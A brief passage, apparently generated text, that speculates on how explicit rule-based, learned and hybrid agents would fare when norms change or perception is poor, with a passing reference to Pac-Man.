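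The explicit agent should do best when the norm changes, because somebody can edit one rule. The learned agent might do best when perception is poor, if it learned in training to slow down when the detector's confidence is low. To justify hybrids, the mixed agent would have to keep most of both advantages. It could lose both if a new norm blocked the routes that its trained policy relied on, as happened in *Pac-Man*.
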